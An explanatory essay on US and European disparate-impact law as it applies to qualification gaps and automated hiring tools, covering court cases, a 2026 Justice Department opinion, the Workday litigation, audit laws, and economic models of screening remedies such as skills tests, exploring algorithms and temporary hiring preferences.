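The Supreme Court established disparate-impact liability in *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement, and made such claims harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the doctrine into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case.

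1. The applicant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A qualification gap can affect the result at every step. In a June 2026 opinion for the EEOC, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, argued that courts should read each step more favourably to employers, but courts do not have to follow that opinion.

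### Who belongs in the comparison?

An applicant who wants to show a disparity has to choose a comparison group. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about intentional discrimination near St Louis, the Supreme Court held that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the local labour market, not with the district's pupils. The boundaries of that market were still open to dispute. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the city of St Louis was included and 5.7% if it was not, compared with less than 2% in Hazelwood's schools.

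In *Wards Cove*, the Court applied similar reasoning to an Alaskan salmon cannery, where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in the better jobs were white. It held that this disparity did not establish a disparate impact, because many of the better jobs required skills that cannery workers might not have. The Court feared that employers would otherwise adopt quotas to avoid lawsuits.

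In the earlier example, the choice of pool determines whether there is a disparity at all.

| Comparison pool | Group A advances | Group B advances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| Applicants able to do the job | 64% | 52% | 0.82 |
| Applicants with the credential | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

If the credential is the practice in dispute, the comparison an employer would prefer, in the last row, has the included-variable bias described earlier. It also assumes what the employer is supposed to prove. Nobody in *Hazelwood* disputed that teachers needed to be qualified to teach. So a sensible pool includes everyone who meets the requirements that neither side challenges.

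The middle row comes closest to what most people mean by "qualified", but employers seldom know which applicants could do the job. That row also clears the four-fifths threshold, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z is about 3.7), so an applicant could argue that it matters anyway.

Applicant data may also understate a disparity if a published requirement discourages people from applying. Suppose that 300 of the 700 people in group B without the credential see the requirement in the advertisement and don't apply. Group B then has 700 applicants, of whom 320 advance, and its impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.91 even though 60 fewer people from the group advance. The Supreme Court recognised this problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a challenge to height and weight rules for prison guards in Alabama, and accepted national figures on women's height and weight instead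 of data on applicants.

### Did the rule cause the disparity?

*Wards Cove* also required applicants to identify the specific practice that causes the disparity, and the 1991 Act largely kept that requirement. As an exception, a court may treat a decision process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That exception could matter for software that combines hundreds of résumé details into one score.

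The cause of a disparity is harder to identify when the groups arrive with different credentials. The 12-point gap in the example depends on both the credential gap and the weight the rule gives the credential. An employer could blame the schools for the credential gap. The applicant could reply that the employer chose the weight, and that the disparity would vanish without it. *Griggs* supports the applicant, because Duke Power lost even though it did not run the schools that had left its Black employees with fewer diplomas.

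The Office of Legal Counsel takes the narrower view that the practice itself, and not "external factors", must have caused the disparity. It also criticises the EEOC for telling employers in its guidelines to consider the effects of discrimination by other people and institutions, which is close to what economists call systemic discrimination. If "external factors" includes unequal schooling, very few rules that reward credentials could cause a disparate impact on this view. That would be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*.

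### How good a reason does the employer need?

Title VII does not define business necessity. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact normally has to validate it in one of three ways. *Criterion-related validity* means that scores correlate with job performance. *Content validity* means that the procedure samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist. *Construct validity* means that the procedure measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential documentation requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It argues that this burden pushes employers towards selecting by race to avoid having to produce a validation study.

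In the example, 80% of credential holders and 30% of other applicants could do the job well. The correlation between holding the credential and being able to do the job well is therefore about 0.49, higher than for any selection method in Sackett and colleagues' list. An employer with sound evidence of this relationship would have a strong defence. If the credential were years of experience, which has a validity of .07, the employer would struggle to satisfy the guidelines unless experience mattered much more than usual in that job.

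Under the Justice Department's reading, even the second employer would probably win. The opinion requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and it presumes that common requirements are job-related. Its list of common requirements includes high-school graduation, although the Supreme Court struck down that requirement in *Griggs*. The opinion suggests that *Griggs* involved at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a written test the day Title VII took effect.

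This fits the opinion's broader argument that disparate-impact law is a way to detect hidden intent. On this view, a requirement that excludes one group is suspicious if it is useless, because a useful requirement has an innocent explanation. The opinion draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court required a strong inference of intentional discrimination under part of the Voting Rights Act. But *Callais* was about voting, and the Court said in *Griggs* that a practice that works as a barrier can be unlawful even without discriminatory intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII twenty years after *Griggs* without adding an intent requirement.

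### Finding a better test

An employer can lose at the third step even if the credential it requires is valid. Suppose the applicant proposes a skills test that 70% of people who can do the job and 18% of people who can't would pass, whatever their group or credentials. The test would advance 466 people from group A and 414 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.89. The total of 880 is the same as under the employer's rule, but 700 of them would be able to do the job, compared with 584 under that rule.

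At $30 per applicant, the test would cost $60,000. The Office of Legal Counsel treats cost as part of whether an alternative is equally effective, and says an applicant should lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Its view on cost comes from *Wards Cove*, which quoted a 1988 opinion that only four justices had joined. But the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, so how much weight to give cost is open to argument. It would help an applicant to show that 116 more capable candidates are worth $60,000 to the employer.

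### The limit on correcting results by race

An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.76 could raise it to 0.8 by advancing another 20 people from group B, but choosing them because of their race would ordinarily be disparate treatment. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests, which rules out the group-specific thresholds that Hardt and colleagues describe.

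*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also limits when an employer can throw out test results because of race. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which White firefighters did better than others, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that fear of a lawsuit was not enough and that the employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable if it kept the results. A low impact ratio alone does not meet that standard, because the employer might have a good defence and there might be no better alternative.

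In *Ricci*, the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further than *Ricci* in restricting employers. It considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that reading, a firm might be liable if it adopted the skills test to raise its impact ratio, but not if it did so because the test found more good bookkeepers. The Court has never decided whether disparate-impact liability is itself compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

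### Federal enforcement since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025 with the stated aim of ending disparate-impact liability in every area of law "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order directed agencies to give such cases low priority. Neither the order nor the Office of Legal Counsel can repeal Title VII.

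In announcing the opinion, the Justice Department said businesses could use aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups got different results. That is too reassuring, because the opinion lacks the force of law and employers can still be liable, as Crowell & Moring point out. Former agency leaders called it a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

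The EEOC has been withdrawing its own guidance. It rescinded its 1979 affirmative action guidelines in July 2026. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that rescinding the 1978 guidelines, as planned, would leave the business-necessity defence in place but remove the standard method of proving it. Employers who followed the guidelines could previously expect courts to accept their evidence. Courts may continue to use the same validation principles, so the National Law Review advises employers to keep their records.

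Two other proposals affect the data that auditors need. One would end the annual reports in which large private employers count their workers by job category, race and sex. Employers have had to file these reports for 60 years, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), and the EEOC estimates that they cost employers about $273 million a year. The reports describe workforces, so losing them would mostly hamper comparisons like the one in *Hazelwood*. The other proposal would drop the duty to keep the records that outcome audits depend on, which allow analysis of selection procedures by race and sex.

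### *Mobley v. Workday*

With federal agencies stepping back, private lawsuits matter more. The most prominent one over hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software handles applications for many large employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance it later deleted (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*).

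In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective action against Workday under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday argued that the applicants' qualifications differed too much for a joint case. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* notes that such differences don't prevent certification at this early stage. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*., the judge kept claims under California law in the case in June 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age.

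The age claims are partly protected from the change in federal policy, because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not cover them. But employers can defend against them more easily, because the age statute lets an employer justify a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, without proving business necessity.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its software on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past bias. Workday denies this and says that its tools assess qualifications and employers make the decisions. In filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the new classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence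 that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective, and that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation.

Workday also notes that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence either way, because rejection is the normal result whether or not a feature is on. By the plaintiffs' figures, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would measure how much more often each group failed when a feature was on, ideally job by job, since pooled data hid most of the adverse impact at pymetrics.

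No court has yet decided whether the software had a disparate impact or whether differences in qualifications would justify one. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### New York City and the states

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before an employer uses them, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out a category with less than 2% of the data, and must state how many people were excluded because their category was unknown.

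The ratios make no adjustment for qualifications. The employer in the example would publish 0.76 whether the credential predicted performance perfectly or not at all. It could still use the tool, since the city sets no minimum ratio. Applicants can learn about disparities, but the law doesn't require anyone to explain or reduce them. An employer may still be reluctant to publish a figure that a lawyer could use at the first step of a Title VII case.

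Compliance appears to be low. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may have had nothing to publish, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but the city has seldom looked for violations. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

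Several states go further than disclosure. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated systems and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect in October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. SB 5 doesn't settle whether a particular credential is a good enough reason to reject someone.

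### Europe

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Its definition of *direct discrimination* is slightly wider than the economists' definition used so far, because it can include criteria that are inseparable from a protected characteristic. For instance, an employer that rejects applicants because they are pregnant discriminates directly on grounds of sex, even if it never looks at anyone's sex.

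*Indirect discrimination* is the European counterpart of disparate impact. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) explains in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that it covers a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The practice is lawful if it has an *objective justification*. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the practice pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. EU employment directives require the means to be "appropriate and necessary".

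In the EU, the employer has the burden of showing why a less harmful test would not work, because this is part of proving that its own test is necessary. The table applies the different rules to the example.

| Issue | Title VII | Office of Legal Counsel's reading | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12-point gap | Applicant proves that the rule causes it | Applicant proves that the rule causes it, apart from external factors | Applicant presents facts that suggest indirect discrimination |
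| The credential | Employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Employer shows that it helps to serve a valid purpose | Employer proves that it is an appropriate means to a legitimate aim |
| The skills test | Applicant proves that it is equally effective and has less impact | Applicant proves the same, and loses if cost or effectiveness is debatable | Employer proves that the credential is necessary despite the alternative |

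If the credential predicts ability as well as the example assumes, the employer should win on the second row everywhere, and the outcome depends on the skills test. The applicant's chances on that issue are best in the EU. If the credential is a weak predictor, such as years of experience, the employer is at serious risk of losing under European law and the usual understanding of Title VII, but probably not under the Justice Department's.

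Zuiderveen Borgesius doubts, however, that many applicants can get as far as the first row. A rejected person sees one decision and cannot tell how the software treated everyone else. The standards are also open-ended, so it is hard to predict which justifications a court will accept.

Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, propose that experts map the causal paths to a decision and sort the mediators into proxies, such as a home address, and "explaining" variables, such as a record of community service. The explaining variables resemble the resolving variables described earlier. Obtaining the evidence could be the main obstacle. The paper describes an American criminal case in which experts said reverse-engineering a DNA-matching program would take up to eight and a half years, and the court relied on general expert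 opinion about the program instead. Such opinion would be inadequate in a hiring case, because generally accurate software can still have a large disparate impact on one employer's applicants.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers of such software must examine their data for bias, document how the system works, keep logs and allow for human oversight. The Act sets no impact ratio and no standard for which qualification gaps are acceptable, so that is still a matter for equality law. The original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Whether they bind a provider today depends on that amendment. Either way, indirect discrimination by hiring software is unlawful in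 the EU.

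## What happens when employers change screening to offset the gap?

An employer can change its screening by testing skills instead of counting credentials, giving untested applicants a chance, judging credentials in light of an applicant's circumstances, or putting equal numbers from each group on the shortlist. These changes mostly help people like Maria, the bookkeeper who had the skill but no diploma, and do less for people like Dana, whose school left her with weaker skills.

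### Dropping degrees and testing skills

Many US employers have removed degree requirements from job advertisements, with little effect on whom they hire. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024) found that the number of roles dropping the requirement almost quadrupled between 2014 and 2023. But when firms dropped it, the share of their hires without a bachelor's degree rose by only about 3.5 percentage points. *Dropping degree requirements doesn't mean hiring without them* (Cunningham, 2025) notes that fewer than 1 in 700 hires across the labour market benefited. Together, these figures imply that the roles that dropped the requirement made up only about 4% of hires, which also limited the effect.

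Later research by OneTen and the Burning Glass Institute found that hiring of workers with other credentials rose by only 2 points, according to BestColleges' *Employers Nix Degree Requirements, But Data Shows Most Still Value College*. BestColleges also reports that 76% of employers prefer candidates with a bachelor's degree even for jobs that don't require one. A recruiter who sees the degree on a résumé can still favor a candidate for it. In Royle's *Goodwill CEO says hiring managers are going behind their bosses backs*, the chief executive of the charity Goodwill says hiring managers are quietly ignoring their companies' policies, though that is one executive's impression.

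Employers who hire people without degrees may benefit from lower turnover. According to a commentary from AEI, a US think tank, these employees are significantly more likely to stay. They may stay because they have fewer offers elsewhere, but the lower turnover would still save the employer money.

Removing a weak credential improves selection only if a better predictor replaces it, and some better predictors have larger group gaps. The table uses the validities and Black–White differences that Sackett and colleagues collected. It assumes that scores are normally distributed, that the same differences hold among applicants, and that half of White applicants pass the cut-off.

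| Screening method | Validity | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | .07 | 31% | 0.62 |
| Structured interview | .42 | 41% | 0.82 |
| Job knowledge test | .40 | 29% | 0.59 |
| Work sample test | .33 | 25% | 0.50 |

An employer that replaced an experience requirement with structured interviews would predict performance better and select the groups more equally. A work sample test would also predict performance better, but fewer Black applicants would pass. That alone doesn't make the test unfair, since the groups' skills may differ.

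Structured interviews have the best figures in the table, but they take too much staff time for most employers to interview every applicant. Those employers would still use a quicker first screen to choose whom to interview, and any gap it produced would remain.

### A first job for people without a record

Employers have little reason to try out beginners if most of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a beginner's first job costs the employer $100 more than the work is worth. Four in ten beginners turn out to be good, and each of these later earns an extra $500 because other employers can see their record. The expected benefit is $200 per beginner, twice the cost, but it goes to the worker, and the employer loses $100.

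The beginner could solve this by accepting $100 less, if the law and their savings allow it, but few beginners on online job platforms offer to work for less. A survey of workers in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets* (Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu, 2025) found two likely reasons: workers think employers will take a low wage as a sign of low quality, and they are unsure of their own ability.

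In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested what happens when someone else pays for the trial. She hired 952 workers in an online marketplace and gave each a brief or detailed public evaluation. Being hired substantially improved workers' later employment, and so did getting a detailed evaluation instead of a brief one. Because she chose the workers at random, the improvement can't be due to her picking the best ones.

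Workers in both evaluation groups got a job, so the extra benefit of a detailed evaluation came from better information about them. This is direct field evidence that a lack of proof of ability holds people back. The job may also have taught the workers something, so a first job could help people who lack ability too.

Pallais studied beginners in general, not a disadvantaged group, and online freelancing differs from most employment. Some of the beginners' later jobs may also have come at the expense of other workers. But in the audit of automotive firms described earlier, one previous job raised callbacks much more for Black applicants than for White applicants. If that pattern is typical, giving beginners from both groups a first job would narrow the gap between them. A government or an industry association has more reason to pay for this than a single firm does.

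### Algorithms that explore

A firm that hires often can get more of the benefit of a trial, because what it learns about one applicant helps it judge similar ones later. Standard hiring software does not factor this in. It ranks applicants by predicted success, using records of people the firm has already considered, so people with unfamiliar backgrounds may never get the chance to show that a low prediction was wrong.

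An exploring algorithm adds an allowance for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of success + allowance for uncertainty

Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 20% with an allowance of 2 points, and another has 17% with an allowance of 8. A standard algorithm would rank the first applicant higher, but an exploring one would add the allowances and rank the second higher, by 25 to 22. The interview result then makes estimates for similar people more precise, so their allowance shrinks.

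*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) simulated both approaches with 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The algorithms trained on applications from 2016 and 2017, then chose whom to interview from later applicants, about 13% of whom were Black or Hispanic. The third column below is calculated from these shares.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Their interview rate relative to White and Asian applicants | Interviewees eventually hired |
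|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 0.69 | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 2.15 | 27% |

The exploring algorithm did much better than the recruiters on both counts, but it produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard algorithm. It would also fail an outcome audit in the opposite direction, because White and Asian applicants would get interviews at 0.47 times the rate of Black and Hispanic applicants. Li and colleagues' main version uses race and sex as inputs, which raises the legal problem of group-based selection. A version without those inputs still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

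The researchers estimated the algorithms' hiring figures from interviewed applicants with similar records, so the figures depend on the ignorability assumption described earlier. The researchers checked this assumption using the firm's random assignment of applications to recruiters. If recruiters had spotted promising people in ways the data don't show, the applicants chosen by the strictest recruiters should have done best in the interviews, but they did no better than those chosen by lenient ones.

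"Success" here means getting and accepting an offer, so the algorithms were predicting the firm's own decisions. Performance ratings and promotion records pointed in the same direction, but only a few employees had them, so this is weak evidence. The study also can't show how recruiters would react to the unfamiliar candidates an exploring algorithm would send them.

Exploration addresses missing proof. If applicants with a certain background really do lack the skills, the algorithm will learn that and stop favouring them.

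### Judging a credential by how hard it was to get

An employer can also keep the credential but interpret it in light of the applicant's school or circumstances. In the earlier example, half of each group had high ability, but group B faced more obstacles to a degree. Suppose the groups are the former pupils of two schools, with 1,000 from each. From school A, 600 went on to earn degrees, and 67% of them have high ability, compared with 86% of the 350 who earned degrees from school B's group.

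If the employer fills 500 places at random from the 950 graduates, it will hire about 368 people with high ability. If it takes all 350 graduates from school B first, it will hire 400 such people. Reading the degree in context would therefore improve the workforce and help school B's pupils. It would also reverse the disparity, since the employer would select 35% of school B's former pupils and only 15% of school A's.

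Considering context helps applicants less if they lack the credential. In this example, 31% of school B's non-graduates have high ability, compared with 25% of school A's. Lacking a degree therefore counts slightly less against an applicant from school B, but a graduate of either school is still more likely to have high ability. Maria would need a test or a trial to show hers.

Context can also count against an applicant. Dana's diploma course had no trained teacher, so an employer who knew this might reasonably trust the diploma less. A credential from a poor school can indicate more ability if the school made it hard to earn, or less if the school taught little for it. An employer needs performance data by school to tell which applies, and few employers have enough employees from each school.

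None of the field experiments described here tested contextual reading, and the closest evidence is discouraging. When Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers that Black applicants had faced discrimination in getting first jobs, the managers still rated them lower for having less experience. Li and colleagues describe a debate about letting evaluators use their judgement, which allows them to take adversity into account but also to follow their own biases and preferences. A fixed formula would limit those biases, but it would treat all of a school's pupils alike.

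Context might help Dana if the job includes training, because coming second in a badly taught class may be a sign that she would learn quickly.

### Equal numbers on the shortlist

Some employers require a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women, however many of each applied, and leave the final choice to a manager. This *equal selection* rule is stricter than demographic parity when fewer women apply.

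Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show why a balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring, even when managers are unbiased. Suppose that 700 men and 300 women apply, with the same distribution of scores. The software shortlists the top 50 of each, which is the top 7% of men and the top 17% of women, so the women on the shortlist have lower scores on average. If the manager then hires ten people using the same criteria as the software, about seven will be men, the same as without the balanced shortlist. If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the software's, about five will be men.

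Parasurama and Ipeirotis estimated how closely the two sets of criteria match in real hiring, using records of about 799,000 applicants to eight US technology companies. The average correlation was 0.43. They then calculated the effect equal selection would have in jobs where fewer women than men applied.

| Type of job | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
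| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Customer service and account management | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| All such jobs | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The share of women falls from 50% to 41% even though the calculation assumes that managers treat men and women alike. Engineering had the lowest final share of women but gained the most, 13 points. Its correlation was close to the average, so the low share mostly reflects how few women applied.

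The researchers' remedy is to shortlist men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In simulations, more women were hired under this rule than under any other tested, with little loss of quality. But the companies' records didn't include job performance, so the researchers had to generate the quality scores themselves. They also assumed that managers wouldn't change their behaviour, but a manager who thinks that women are on the list only because of the rule may start to discount them.

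Equal selection is also an imprecise response to a qualification gap. Its effect depends on how many people from each group apply, and a group can have few applicants without any gap in qualifications. The rule uses separate cut-offs for men and women, which is legally risky in the United States. The rule would help Maria if the manager then gave everyone on the shortlist a bookkeeping test, but not if the manager looked for a diploma again.

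### How applicants respond

All the calculations so far treat applicants' skills as fixed. But people decide how much to learn partly based on what they expect to gain from it, so a screening rule can change the gap it was meant to offset.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) models what happens when employers change screening to offset the gap. In the model, workers decide whether to train for a skilled job. Employers can't see who has trained, but they see each worker's group and a test result. The numbers below are invented to fit the paper's main example.

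Training costs each worker between $0 and $10,000, with costs spread evenly over that range in each group, and the skilled job is worth $10,000 to whoever gets it. Trained workers pass the test 60% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. An untrained worker in the skilled job loses the employer four times as much as a trained worker earns it, so the employer gives the job to workers with unclear results only if at least 80% of them are trained.

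1. Suppose that employers accept unclear results from group A. A trained member is sure of the job and an untrained one has a 20% chance, so training is worth $8,000 and 80% of the group train. Of the group's unclear results, 89% then come from trained workers, so employers are right to accept them.
2. Suppose that employers reject unclear results from group B. A trained member has a 60% chance and an untrained one has none, so training is worth $6,000 and 60% train. Only 75% of the group's unclear results come from trained workers, so employers are right to reject them.

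Employers' beliefs about each group turn out to be correct, although the groups started out identical. As a result, 84% of group A and 36% of group B get skilled jobs. No single employer can change this, because workers train for the whole market.

Suppose the government requires employers to give skilled jobs to both groups at the same rate. If group B is less than a tenth of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to keep group A's standard and lower group B's. To match group A's rate of 84%, employers must accept all of group B's unclear results and half of its failures. An untrained member of group B now has a 60% chance of getting the job, so training is worth only $4,000 and fewer people train. Employers must then accept even more failures, and the share who train keeps falling until it reaches 20%. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing* outcome. The groups hold skilled jobs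 at equal rates, but employers have more reason than before to think that group B is less skilled. If the government drops the rule, employers will go back to rejecting group B's unclear results.

The same policy can also work. Suppose the skilled job is worth $5,000, and an employer loses only as much on an untrained worker in that job as it gains on a trained one. Employers then accept applicants with unclear results if at least half of them are trained. At first, 40% of group A and 30% of group B train, and employers again accept applicants with unclear results only from group A. To accept both groups at the same rate, they must accept group B's applicants with unclear results and one in seven of those who fail. This raises the value of training for group B from $3,000 to about $3,430, so more of the group trains and employers need to accept fewer applicants who fail.

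| Share of group B who train | Skilled job worth $5,000 | Skilled job worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30% | 60% |
| After one round | 34% | 40% |
| After two rounds | 37% | 27% |
| In the long run | 40% | 20% |
| Group A throughout | 40% | 80% |

In the first case, the groups end up equally skilled and employers choose to treat them alike, so the government can drop the rule. The outcomes differ because the preference raises the reward for training in the first case and lowers it in the second. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that a preference will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about training, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. Neither condition holds in a skilled profession with good tests and high pay, where people often most want a preference to work.

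Coate and Loury also consider groups that start out unequal because worse schooling makes training more costly for group B. Even without any stereotype, a modest preference for group B can then put more of its members into skilled jobs while widening the gap in skills. This happens if both groups already face fairly lenient standards, since lowering group B's standard further makes training less necessary. If the standards are strict, lowering group B's makes the job attainable and encourages its members to train. Coate and Loury suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

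These results are theoretical, and the schooling data fit them only partly. The model implies that people who expect unfair treatment will invest less in themselves, but Lang and Manove found that Black students in the United States got more schooling than White students with the same test scores, perhaps because they had a greater need for a diploma to convince employers.

### A temporary rule for first jobs

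Hu and Chen (2018), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, propose requiring employers to hire from each group in proportion to its share of the population for entry-level jobs. Workers then compete on their records for permanent jobs, where employers may hire whomever they like.

In Hu and Chen's model, the groups have equal ability, but education costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, meaning that few of its members do well at work. A rule requiring proportional hiring gives more members of that group a first job, and those who perform well raise its reputation. That lowers the cost of education for the next generation, so more of them become qualified. The groups gradually converge until employers would hire proportionally without the rule. If there is enough demand for skilled workers, the disadvantaged group ends up better off than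 under group-blind hiring, and the other group is no worse off.

This result is more optimistic than Coate and Loury's, largely because of two assumptions. Employers in Hu and Chen's model can see how much education each applicant has, so nobody gets an entry-level job without any, whereas Coate and Loury's employers sometimes have to accept people who failed the test. Hu and Chen also assume that one generation's success lowers the cost of education for the next, while training costs in Coate and Loury's model never change. The proposal could therefore help people who lack ability as well as those who only lack proof of it, but mainly in later generations. Dana would benefit only if her first job taught her what her school had not.

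Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge but don't show how many years it would take. An employer following the rule would also have to set a different education cut-off for each group, which US law restricts.

Some field evidence suggests that gains from a temporary preference can last after it ends. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Miller, in which temporary affirmative action led to persistent gains in minority representation, and a 1990 study by Whatley with a similar finding about firms that integrated after the First World War. These findings don't show that better education caused the gains, since employers may simply have learned that workers they used to reject were good at the job.
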